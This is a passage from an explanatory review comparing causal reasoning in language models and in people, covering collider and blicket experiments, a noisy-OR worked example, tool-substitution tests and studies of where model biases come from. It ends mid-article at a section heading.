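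The exceptions were mostly small or older models. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not explain away when they answered directly, and Flash-Lite also violated independence. Both began to explain away when they used chain-of-thought. But chain-of-thought slightly lowered the explaining-away scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini, and it made the Markov violations of Claude 3.5 Haiku worse. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, explained away strongly and treated the causes as fully independent.

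Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers nevertheless had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students' answers, and chain-of-thought raised Flash-Lite's correlation from about 0.34 to the same level. A model can rank the questions much as students do and still follow the stated causes more strictly, because rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between answers. For example, a model that answers 95 where students answer 75, and 5 where they answer 25, can put the questions in the same order.

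GPT-4o's results show most clearly why the two research groups disagree. In the blicket game, it was less accurate under AND rules than under OR rules, which GX-Chen and colleagues compare to the adult preference for single causes. In the collider task, it avoided a Markov violation that is common among adults. If training on human text passed on every human bias, GPT-4o should have shown both biases.

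### How unmentioned causes weaken explaining away

The students' low explaining-away score looks like an error, but it need not be one. To see why, one needs a formula for how the causes produce the effect. Dettki and colleagues use a "leaky noisy-OR" rule:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, meaning the probability that each produces the effect when it is present. C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, so an absent cause drops out of the formula. The background rate or "leak", b, is the probability that the effect occurs when neither cause is present, because of something not mentioned in the story. For the wet grass, b could be the probability that dew wet it. The effect fails to occur only if the background and every cause that is present fail to produce it.

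Suppose each of two causes is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8, and the background rate is 0.1. With one cause present, the probability of the effect is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. With both present, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964. With neither, it is 0.1.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of rain when the grass is wet. If the sprinkler was off, the grass is wet with probability 0.82 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't. Since rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand, the probability of rain is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89. If the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54. The explaining-away score is the difference, 0.35. The table compares this score with that of a reader who assumes weaker causes and a higher background rate.

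| | Strength 0.8, background 0.1 | Strength 0.5, background 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the effect with neither cause | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| With one cause | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| With both causes | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Probability of one cause, given the effect and no other cause | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Given the effect alone | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Given the effect and the other cause | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Explaining-away score | 0.35 | 0.09 |

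The second reader applied Bayes' rule perfectly and got the same score as the students. Almost all the difference between the two readers comes from the case where the other cause, the sprinkler, is absent. In that case, wet grass is strong evidence of rain if dew is rare, but weaker evidence if dew is common, because dew could easily have wet the grass. When the sprinkler ran, both readers give rain a probability only slightly above the 0.5 they started with.

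The background rate matters more here than the strength of the causes. Raising the background from 0.1 to 0.4 while leaving the strength at 0.8 reduces the score from 0.35 to 0.16. Lowering the strength to 0.5 while leaving the background at 0.1 reduces it only to 0.26. The score stays above zero as long as the causes have some strength and the effect is not certain to occur without them. So a negative score conflicts with the noisy-OR rule, but a small positive score may only show that someone expects unmentioned causes.

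That expectation is reasonable for the topics in the stories. A student who reads that urbanization and low interest in religion cause social mobility surely suspects that other things do too. A model that takes the story literally is more consistent with the text but can be badly wrong about the world. Someone who assumes that the causes are fully reliable and that nothing else produces the effect will be certain of one cause whenever the effect is present and the other cause is absent. If the world resembles the right-hand column of the table, the correct probability of that cause is 0.64. Dettki, Wu and Rehder also expect strict models to be useful where human biases are known to do harm, but warn that rule-following may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable.

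### Did the students really expect other causes?

The matching scores show only that the explanation is possible. Dettki and colleagues test it by finding the causal strengths, background rate and prior that best reproduce all 11 of a person's or model's answers. They then subtract the background rate from the average causal strength. The result is 0.7 for the left-hand column above and 0.1 for the right-hand column. A value near 1 means that the person or model treats the stated causes as fully reliable and as the only causes.

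Most models scored higher than the students on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. A few scored lower than the students when they answered directly, but approached or slightly passed them with chain-of-thought. In the workshop paper, Dettki reports that the models with strong explaining away and no Markov violations had background rates of at most 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Those with weak explaining away or Markov violations had background rates from 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths from 0.25 to 0.82. The two columns of the table show typical values for these groups.

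The formula describes both students and language models well. Dettki tested it by fitting it to ten of the eleven questions and predicting the answer to the one left out, repeating this for each question. The predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the students' answers and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The project defines someone's reasoning as normative if some set of values in a causal model fits their answers closely. The students also do well by that definition, even though their assumptions differ from those of most language models.

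The students' answers when the effect was absent also suggest that they did not treat the causes as fully reliable. If a cause always worked, it could not be present when the effect was absent, so the answer would be zero. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of the cause being present should instead be 0.17 for a cause of strength 0.8 and 0.33 for a cause of strength 0.5, whatever the background rate. The students' answers were well above zero, while GPT-4o was the model most inclined to answer zero.

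But unmentioned causes probably do not account for all of the students' weak explaining away. In the four-model study, Dettki and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula separately to each student. When the fitted values are averaged across students, the effect has a probability of about 0.23 with neither cause, 0.71 with one and 0.95 with both. These figures imply an explaining-away score of about 0.18, twice what the students showed. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.34. Averages are a crude guide to 48 people, but the gap suggests that something else also lowered the students' score.

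Some of the gap between students and models may come from the slider the students used to answer. It started at 50, which could have kept their answers near the middle, whereas the models typed a number. The students' lowest and highest average answers were 66 points apart, compared with 95 for GPT-4o and 92 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the slider pulled every answer a third of the way towards 50, a true explaining-away score of 0.35 would appear as 0.23, which is still well above 0.09. But the same pull would make a low probability of the effect without any cause look higher, so the formula would indicate unmentioned causes that the students had never considered.

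### Why Markov violations need another explanation

A high background rate cannot produce a Markov violation. Dew makes wet grass weaker evidence of rain, but this doesn't matter when the state of the grass is unknown. In that case, the noisy-OR rule gives the prior probability of rain whether or not the sprinkler ran, for every value of b, m₁ and m₂. The slider cannot explain the students' violations either, since pulling two answers towards 50 brings them closer together.

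People may imagine a different kind of unmentioned cause, one that affects the two stated causes and not just the effect. For instance, a student might suppose that modern societies tend to be both urban and less religious. The student would then be right to treat urbanization as evidence of low interest in religion. This assumption contradicts the diagram on the students' screen, which had no such link, but the wording of the task leaves more room for it. According to the instructions, each cause can bring about the effect independently, which describes how the causes work but does not strictly rule out that they tend to occur together.

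Another explanation is that people reason from a few imagined cases. Dettki and colleagues tested a version of this idea called the mutation sampler, in which a person imagines a typical case where everything is present or everything is absent, then changes one detail at a time and bases the answer on the cases they imagined. After enough changes, the starting case no longer affects the answers, and they agree with probability theory. If the person makes only a few changes, most of the imagined cases still have both causes present or both absent, so the causes seem to occur together.

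The best-fitting number of steps was 3.7 for the students and between 26 and 44 for the models. The sampler fit the students' answers slightly better than the standard formula did, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. It gave no such improvement for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did improve the fit for GPT-3.5, but with a large number of steps and a negative strength for the causes, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 reasons as people do.

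An association between the causes would also weaken explaining away, which may be why the two biases appear together. If the reader with strength 0.8 and background 0.1 gives one cause a probability of 0.6 when the other is present and 0.4 when it is absent, the explaining-away score falls from 0.35 to 0.21. Learning that the sprinkler ran still makes rain less necessary as an explanation, but the sprinkler is now also evidence for rain. The students' low score could come from this association, from unmentioned causes, or from both. Only the association also explains their Markov violations, so most models' lack of these violations is better evidence than their explaining-away scores that they reason differently from adults.

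### Abstract names and irrelevant text

A model might do well on these questions because it has read about urbanization and social mobility, or even about the original experiment. Dettki, Wu and Rehder therefore changed the prompts in two ways. In the abstract version, they replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In the overloaded version, they added irrelevant text, either mock-Latin filler or sentences from another story, such as a definition of interest rates. They tested all eight combinations of meaningful or abstract names, irrelevant text or none, and direct answers or chain-of-thought.

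In Dettki's thesis, abstract names did little harm overall, so the models probably did not depend on knowledge of the topics. Irrelevant text did more harm. With it, many models explained away less, and Markov violations became more common, though they remained smaller than the students'. Chain-of-thought restored much of what the models had lost.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight conditions, always explaining away strongly, keeping the causes independent and following the stated causes closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied considerably when it answered directly and much less with chain-of-thought. Newer and larger models were generally more stable. The newest models in the thesis are from the GPT-5 family of 2025, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. However, the trend among the tested models gives no reason to expect those to be less strict.

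Dettki and colleagues have no human answers for the abstract or overloaded prompts. Their finding that models given overloaded prompts still had fewer Markov violations than people compares those models with people who read the original stories without distractions. People might also follow the stated causes more strictly if the variables had meaningless names, because a random string gives no hint of what else could cause the effect. If so, part of the difference between students and models would come from what the students knew about societies and economies, not from how they reason about causes.

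The prompts also leave open whether other causes exist, so the students may have pictured a real society while the models treated the text as a complete description. Dettki, Wu and Rehder acknowledge this as a possible reason for the gap. One could test it with two versions of the story, one stating that nothing else causes the effect and the other that many other things do. If the students' explaining away became stronger with the first version and the models' became weaker with the second, the gap would be mainly due to how they interpreted the task.

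All of these results come from a single causal structure, and the instructions state its rule, which is that each cause alone is enough to produce the effect (an OR rule). In a blicket test, by contrast, finding the rule is part of the task. The collider results therefore do not refute those of GX-Chen and colleagues, because a model could follow a stated OR rule strictly and still assume one too readily when no rule is stated. A collider whose causes must act together would allow a more direct comparison, and Dettki and colleagues list such causes among the cases still to test.

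## The case that models repeat what people have written about causes

A language model could resemble adults by repeating what they have written about causes, without working out any causes itself. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik make the main argument for this view in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They compare language models to writing, printing and libraries, which they call cultural technologies because they let people use what others have found out. A library holds a great deal of knowledge about causes, all of it discovered by people.

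This argument contrasts how children and language models learn about causes. A child who wants to know what makes a machine light up tries things and watches what happens. If the child's guess is wrong, the machine stays dark. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and training adjusts it towards what the writer wrote, whether or not that was true. Such a model should become good at passing on causal knowledge that people have already put into words, but it should do badly when the answer depends on a causal structure that nobody has described.

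Yiu and her co-authors wrote this before GX-Chen and colleagues ran their blicket tests, but the argument also applies to those tests. If the models took their preference for single causes from human text, we would learn something about the text from their resemblance to adults, but very little about how the models reason.

One step in this argument is doubtful, because predicting text may sometimes require working out causes, for instance when the next line of a lab report gives the result of an experiment. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2023 study in which Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on passive data. Those models learned strategies that also worked on causal structures missing from their training. So learning from text doesn't rule out discovering causes, and only experiments can show whether ordinary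 models can do this.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and her co-authors tested their argument by asking people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they had to choose between a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Rulers and compasses often appear together in text, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. In a second version, people and models only had to choose the object that went best with the compass, which a model can do from associations in text.

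GPT-4 did about as well as people on the association question (83.3% against 84.9%). When choosing a substitute tool, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and her co-authors concluded that learning from text "may not be sufficient to achieve tool innovation". Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, object that GPT-4 scored closer to the children than the children did to the adults, and that nobody takes the children's scores to mean that children can't innovate.

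Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 harder tasks, in which two of the four options were associated with the missing tool. For example, the options for sweeping a floor without a broom were a bucket, laundry detergent, a vase and a wig. The wig is the best choice because its hair works like bristles. The table shows the results of their second experiment, in which 296 people each saw one version of the tasks.

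| | Four options | Four options, judging each object first | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | not tested | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% | not far above Claude 3 Sonnet, at 35.3% |

GPT-4o's score of 86.0% was not reliably different from the human score. The newer models also scored far higher than the older ones. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, often saying that a wig is not a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o chose it every time. Both did very badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, where 80% of people correctly picked the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suspect that it is hard to know a ruler would work without having handled such things.

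These scores count against the idea that models only follow associations, because the associated objects were the wrong answers. They are less of a problem for the milder view that models combine facts people have written down. GPT-4o may have done this, since plenty of text mentions that wigs are made of hair and that brooms have bristles. A blicket test is a better test of discovery, because the learner has to infer from the events which objects in a new game are blickets and can't have read the answer anywhere.

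### From GPT-3 and LaMDA to GPT-5

The first language models to take blicket tests did poorly. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They described a striped machine that followed an AND rule and a dotted machine that followed an OR rule, then gave the models a full set of events for a new machine with three new objects. The models had to identify the blickets and the earlier machine that the new one resembled.

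The models picked the right machine in five of six cases, though in two of these the prompt stated both rules. They were worse at naming the blickets, and only three of the six lists were fully correct. GPT-3 named too many objects, including some that belonged to other machines. When the earlier events left the rules ambiguous, five of six lists contained mistakes, and the models expressed no uncertainty about the rule.

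Yiu and her co-authors count this study as evidence that models cannot find new causal structures. That judgment is too harsh, since the models usually identified the rule. But the published results give only one answer per case, so they can't support a strong conclusion either way. They show no sign of the adult preference for OR rules, because the one wrong choice of machine came when the rule was OR.

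The same study also tested programs that learn by trial and error, some of which played the game for up to three million steps. These programs did well on the machines they had trained on and badly on new kinds, although their training may have included too few kinds for them to learn a general lesson. They acted on the machine and saw what happened, as children do, so hands-on experience is not enough by itself to make a program generalise like a child.

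Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, adapted twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology into text for LaMDA, another Google model. They ran each task ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that LaMDA did as well as a child. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks but only 1.34 on causal ones. The researchers renamed the blickets "zerpdas" because LaMDA's answers kept citing papers about blickets. LaMDA then answered that the zerpda was a bright blue wig, and its scores on four versions of Lucas and colleagues' test of AND and OR rules ranged from 0.44 to 1.12.

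Adults don't answer like that, so these scores aren't evidence for or against an adult-like bias. A task about gears is more informative. LaMDA scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another, but 2.02 when the machine needed two gears to push against each other. The researchers suggest that LaMDA relied on the kinds of causal relationship most common in text. Children in the original gear study accepted the unusual relationship as readily as the common one.

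Later models do far better. In 2026, GPT-5 solved nearly all of Samiei and colleagues' AND games, whose answers it could not have read anywhere. The claim that language models cannot find a causal structure nobody has described is therefore out of date, at least for structures this simple. The rest of the view could still be right, because a model that learns well from evidence may still have taken its prior beliefs from text.

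Dhole (2026), in *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, calls most tasks of this kind trivial for the best current models but didn't test any of those models. The benchmark is meant for small models trained on text suited to children, and Dhole tested two, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. The smaller model answered 7 of 11 blicket questions correctly and the larger one 8. On another causal task, the smaller model got 9 right and the larger only 2. The 11 questions in each task are variants of a single original, so one misleading feature could produce most of the errors. None of the questions tests AND and OR rules. Still, small models like these could help trace a bias to its source, because researchers know exactly what text they learned from and can change it.

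### Does a bias come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it with examples of good answers and often with human ratings. The model could pick up a human bias at either stage.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes two contrasting earlier findings. Hagendorff and colleagues found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while Itay Itzhak and others found that fine-tuning could add biases that a pretrained model lacked. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this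 with three random seeds and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. A score is the difference between a model's answers to a neutral question and to one with a biasing element added, such as an irrelevant number that might serve as an anchor.

They then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. For fine-tuning data, the average distances were 1.24 between models with the same data and 1.28 between models with different data. Pretraining mattered more, although the difference is modest. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

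A bias can depend on pretraining and yet appear only after fine-tuning, so it isn't enough to test a pretrained model. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After the usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data. Even if a pretrained model showed no preference for OR rules, its training text could still be the source of the preference in the finished model.

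But "pretraining" includes more than the training text. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and Itzhak and colleagues do not identify which part of pretraining shapes the biases.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked one model, Olmo-3-7B, through all its stages of training. They asked it for thousands of arbitrary choices and checked whether its favourite answer to each question persisted across 30 rewordings. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the model nearly always gave the monarch, whatever the wording. Asked for a random number, it favoured 42, but it mostly gave other numbers when the question was reworded. The share of questions with a favourite that persisted rose only from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% by the end of fine-tuning, while the share with a favourite that did not persist rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

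If causal preferences follow the same pattern, rewording the prompt is an easy first check on where they come from. In GX-Chen and colleagues' game, the gap between OR and AND rules persisted across several styles of prompt, which would be weak evidence that it comes from pretraining.

Comparing a pretrained model directly with its fine-tuned version is hard because the format of the question can change the result. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies hints that lead a model to give up a correct answer, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong one. Four of the five pretrained models in that study gave up correct answers after such hints only 0.2% to 4% as often as their fine-tuned versions.

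Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found instead that most pretrained models follow hints readily if the question is in plain text. In chat format, most of these models rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. On plain-text questions, four of six models were less likely to follow hints after fine-tuning. Yet fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary examples without hints was enough to make it follow hints in chat. A comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned models on a blicket test would need a format that both can handle.

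The effect of human ratings is also hard to isolate. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the values that reward models favour to the pretrained models they are built from. A bias that enters at this stage may therefore still come from the pretraining text.

None of these experiments used a blicket test or a collider. A preference for single causes could plausibly come from pretraining, but the experiments support this only by analogy, because they studied framing, butterflies and misleading hints.

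### Changing what a model reads about causes

Joshi and colleagues studied causal biases by changing the training text. They trained Llama 2 further on simple invented statements about numbered events, such as that one event preceded another. They then checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the claim that the first event caused the second, that the second caused the first, or that neither caused the other.

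A model trained on text that always mentioned the earlier event first identified the true cause in 93% of test sentences that mentioned the cause first, but in only 2% of those that mentioned the effect first. When the training text always mentioned the later event first, the model scored 0% on cause-first sentences and 100% on effect-first ones. It had learned to pick the cause by its position in the sentence rather than by when it happened.

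Mixing the word order in the training text reduced this error but exposed another. Given a statement that one event came before another, the models tended to infer that the first had caused the second. This is the post hoc fallacy, which people also commit. The larger Llama 2 models committed it more often than the smaller ones. Joshi and colleagues then added sentences stating whether one event caused another. After that, the model more often answered that two events were unrelated, even for pairs that the new sentences hadn't mentioned.

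Changes to the text can therefore create one causal bias and reduce another. But the statements about timing contained no human judgments about causes, so the models can't have copied the post hoc fallacy from them. The models may have learned it in pretraining, or it may come from how they generalise. The experiment doesn't show which.

The error about word order matters for the transmission view because a model could learn it from writers who don't make it. People don't believe that whatever a sentence mentions first must be the cause. But Joshi and colleagues suspect that the original training text supports this shortcut, which would make sense if people often write causes first.

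The preference for single causes might have a similar origin. Someone who knows that a microwave needs both electricity and a pressed button will still write that pressing the button started it, because readers will assume the electricity. A model trained on many such sentences could learn a preference for single causes even if the writers had none. Researchers could begin to check this possibility by counting how often writers mention both causes when an effect needed two.

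A model can also come to resemble people without training on human prose. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model only on a million computer-generated equations. They then used its internal representations of various gambles to predict which ones people would choose. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in a large set of human choices, compared with 21% for the same network without training. The researchers had to fit the predictions to human data, so the model would not necessarily choose like a person without this fitting. Still, it had learned something relevant to human decisions from arithmetic alone. Similarly, a model and an adult might both favour OR rules because such rules are easier to apply, not because the model learned the preference from people.

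A more direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often causes act together, then fine-tune both in the same way and give them Lucas and colleagues' question about object D. If the copy pretrained mostly on text about single causes rejected D after AND training and the other accepted it, the difference would come from the pretraining text.

### Textbooks are human writing too

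In the simplest version of the transmission view, a model gives whatever answer a typical adult would give. The collider results are a serious objection to this version, because most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested did not commit the Markov violations that the students did.

A defender of the view can reply that people have also written textbooks on probability and logic. Some of these explain colliders with the same example of rain and a sprinkler. A model could repeat the textbook answer without working it out, just as it could repeat an everyday mistake.

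The reply is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test. If defenders can attribute every adult-like error to everyday prose and every correct answer to a textbook, no result could count against the view. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which questions will lead models to repeat everyday prose and which will lead them to repeat textbooks.

The transmission view plausibly predicts that questions worded like textbook exercises, as Dettki and colleagues' questions largely are, will get textbook answers. Researchers could test this by putting the same facts into a news report or a conversation between neighbours, and giving both the original and everyday versions to models and people. If the models made the students' errors only in the everyday versions, that would support the transmission view. If they treated the causes as independent in every version, they would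 more likely have learned a general rule, even if it first came from a textbook.

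## Is the preference for single causes an error?

The preference for single causes may or may not be a mistake. In Lucas and colleagues' experiment, object D failed to start the machine alone and then started it together with F. Three things could explain why someone says after AND training that D is not a blicket. They may have a reasonable prior, because most machines they have met needed only one cause. They may find AND rules harder to discover, because these take more searching. Or they may fail to update, keeping the OR rule despite the evidence against it.

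These explanations make different predictions. If the preference is a reasonable prior, enough evidence should overcome it. If it comes from a harder search, it should mainly hurt people and models that choose their own tests, and matter much less for those given a good record. If it comes from a failure to update, it should persist even when the evidence is complete.

### What the ambiguous events support

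Suppose D, E and F each have an even chance of being a blicket and the machine is reliable. There are eight equally probable sets of blickets, from none to all three. The learner sees D and E each fail to light the machine alone, and then sees D and F light it together.

Under an OR rule, these events fit only one of the eight sets, the one in which only F is a blicket. Under an AND rule that needs at least two blickets, they fit two sets, one with D and F and one with all three objects. The events are therefore twice as probable under AND as under OR.

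A learner who initially gave the AND rule a probability of 10% began with odds of 1 to 9. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 9, or 18%, so this learner should say that D is not a blicket. A learner who began at 50% ends at 67% and should say that D is a blicket.

The answer also depends on how common blickets are. If only one object in five is a blicket, the same events are about three times as probable under OR as under AND, because an AND rule needs two blickets in a group of three. Even a learner who began at 50% then ends at 24% and should reject D. Lucas and colleagues showed people in their second experiment that blickets were rare, but they also asked about an extra object, G, that never touched the machine. Without training, children and adults both called G a blicket about half the time, so an even chance is closer to what they believed than one in five.

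### What the AND training supports

People in the AND group saw more informative evidence. In their six training events, only A and C together lit the machine, a pattern that no reliable OR machine could produce.

If the machine malfunctions and reverses one outcome in ten, the probability of the six events given a set of blickets is the product of 0.9 for each outcome the set predicts correctly and 0.1 for each it gets wrong. Under AND, the set of A and C predicts all six, which gives 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The best OR explanation is that none of the objects is a blicket and the light came on once by accident, which gives 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 0.059. Averaging over all eight sets gives 0.098 under AND and 0.009 under OR, so the training favours AND by about 11 to 1.

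The table shows how probable the AND rule should be for learners with different priors. The last two columns give the probability after training, before the new objects appear.

| Prior for AND | After the D, E and F events alone | After one round of training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 55% | 93% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 11% |

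Keeping the OR rule is easy to defend for someone who saw no training. After one round, it is still defensible for someone who thought AND machines were very rare and this machine was unreliable. The adults in the second experiment saw two rounds with different objects. To keep the OR rule, they would have had to believe that two accidents happened, each in exactly the combination that an AND rule would explain. Even a learner who initially gave the AND rule a 1% probability should slightly favour it after both rounds.

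A learner could still doubt the AND rule by assuming that the machine is less reliable. If it reverses one outcome in five, the learner who began by giving AND a 1% chance reaches only 24% after two rounds. But the adults had little reason to assume this, because D failed every time it went on alone, and D and F worked every time they went on together. If the machine reverses only one outcome in a hundred, each round favours AND by about 100 to 1, and a learner who began at 0.1% ends above 90%. Most adults who rejected D after two rounds were therefore either extremely sceptical of AND rules or slow to update. The language models read about only one round, so a low prior is a better excuse for them than for the adults.

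### The priors that fit adults and children

Lucas and colleagues estimated what priors people would need for their answers to make sense. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which infers both which objects are blickets and, at a higher level, how blickets in general affect the machine. When new objects are introduced, the model must infer again which ones are blickets, but it keeps what it learned about how blickets work, so it can apply a rule learned from A, B and C to D, E and F.

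At the higher level, the probability that the machine lights up depends on n, the number of blickets on it:

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

The "bias", b, is a threshold. If n is above b, the machine is more likely to light up than not. ("Bias" here doesn't mean a mistake.) The "gain", g, determines how reliable the machine is, and a high gain gives a sharp change at the threshold. A low threshold and a high gain make an OR machine, while a threshold between one and two makes an AND machine.

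| | Threshold: mean | Threshold: variance | Gain: mean | Gain: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | 5 |
| Children | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With the adults' average values, a single blicket lights the machine 92% of the time. With the children's, one blicket lights it 44% of the time and two light it 72% of the time. The variances matter more than the averages, because they show how firmly each group held its expectations. Lucas and colleagues describe these priors with gamma distributions, which put about 1% of the adults' belief and about 40% of the children's above a threshold of one, where a single blicket fails more often than it works. The adults therefore resemble the learner in the third row of the earlier table, and the children are close to the one in the first.

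Lucas and colleagues chose these priors to fit the answers, so the good fit is not independent evidence that people held them. The total squared error was 0.25 with separate priors for children and adults, and 0.99 with one shared prior. The children's answers also did not look like adult answers with random noise added. But a simple description that ignored the training fit the adults' answers about as well as the hierarchical model did. The adults' answers changed so little with training that they provide almost no evidence about how adults update.

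If adults and children differed only in their priors, AND training should multiply the odds of calling D a blicket by the same factor for both. Among children, the share who called D a blicket was 42% in the baseline group and 92% after AND training, which multiplies the odds by about 16. Among adults, it was 8% and 25%, a factor of about 4. This suggests that adults also gave the evidence less weight. The comparison is rough, because only two of the 26 adults in the baseline group called D a blicket, and because the share of people who say yes is not the probability that any one person assigns.

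Whether a prior of 1% is reasonable depends on how often effects in everyday life need two causes. Lucas and colleagues think it plausible that OR systems are more common, but did not count them. They also point out that adults will be right more often in familiar situations, while children's weaker expectations are an advantage in unfamiliar ones.

### "All blickets", "at least two" and the word "blicket"

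So far, AND has meant that the machine needs any two blickets, but in GX-Chen and colleagues' game it means that every blicket must be on the machine. This changes which sets fit the D, E and F events, and therefore the right answer about D. The last column assumes a learner who has seen no training and starts out treating OR and AND as equally likely.

| Meaning of the AND rule | Sets that fit | Is E a blicket? | Probability that D is a blicket |
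|---|---|---|---|
| At least two blickets needed | D and F; D, E and F | Unknown | 67% |
| All blickets needed, and there are at least two | D and F | No | 67% |
| All blickets needed, and there may be only one | F; D and F | No | 33% |

In the last row, F might be the only blicket. "All blickets" would then mean just F, so the machine would behave exactly like an OR machine with one blicket. A learner with no preference for OR rules should therefore reject D. Even a learner who fully accepted an "all blickets" rule after training could not be sure about D, because the new group might contain only one blicket.

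GX-Chen and colleagues treat "false" as a sign that a model assumed an OR rule. That follows only if the model also assumed that an AND machine comes with at least two blickets. The model could have inferred this from the training, where two of the three objects were blickets, but neither the system messages nor the transcript specifies how many to expect.

The word "blicket" can also produce the same answer if a listener takes "blickets make the machine go" to mean that each blicket can do it alone. This is probably a minor factor for the adults in Berkeley, because most of them also chose a single object when asked to start the machine. It is harder to rule out for the models' answers about D, because nobody asked the models to choose objects to start the machine.

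### Are AND rules harder to find?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the game cannot explain the models' trouble with AND rules, because their information-gain program needed slightly fewer steps for AND rules than for OR rules. Samiei and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their own version of the test. They point out that if A lights the machine by itself, A is certainly a cause, but if A and B light it together, the cause could be A alone, B alone or the combination, so the learner needs further tests.

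Both arguments are right, but about different ways of playing. If an AND machine lights only when all the blickets are on it, it works like an OR machine in reverse, since an OR machine is dark only when all the blickets are off it. Under an OR rule, a player can find the blickets by starting with an empty machine and trying each object alone to see which ones turn the light on. Under an AND rule, the player can start with every object on the machine and remove each object on its own to see which removals turn the light off. Both methods take the same number of tests.

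But the game favours the OR method at the start, because each object has a 90% chance of starting on the floor. A player who moves objects at random therefore begins with a nearly empty machine, which stays dark under an AND rule. This probably explains why, with eight objects, random play eliminated 94% of the false hypotheses under OR but only 88% under AND. With four objects, a random player soon reaches fuller arrangements, and the rates were almost equal (96.8% under OR and 96.4% under AND).

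AND rules are therefore harder for anyone who starts with single objects and then tries combinations, as people and models often do. Testing objects one at a time makes sense for someone who expects single causes, so a strong prior for OR can itself make AND rules harder to find. Better players overcome much of the difficulty. In Samiei and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek's reasoning model solved all 24 OR games but only 8 of 24 AND games, while GPT-5 solved nearly all of both.

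However, a harder search cannot explain all of these results. Adults and models answered the question about D without testing anything first, and GPT-4o made more mistakes under AND even when it received a record with enough evidence to determine the answer.

### Do models update on evidence in a prompt?

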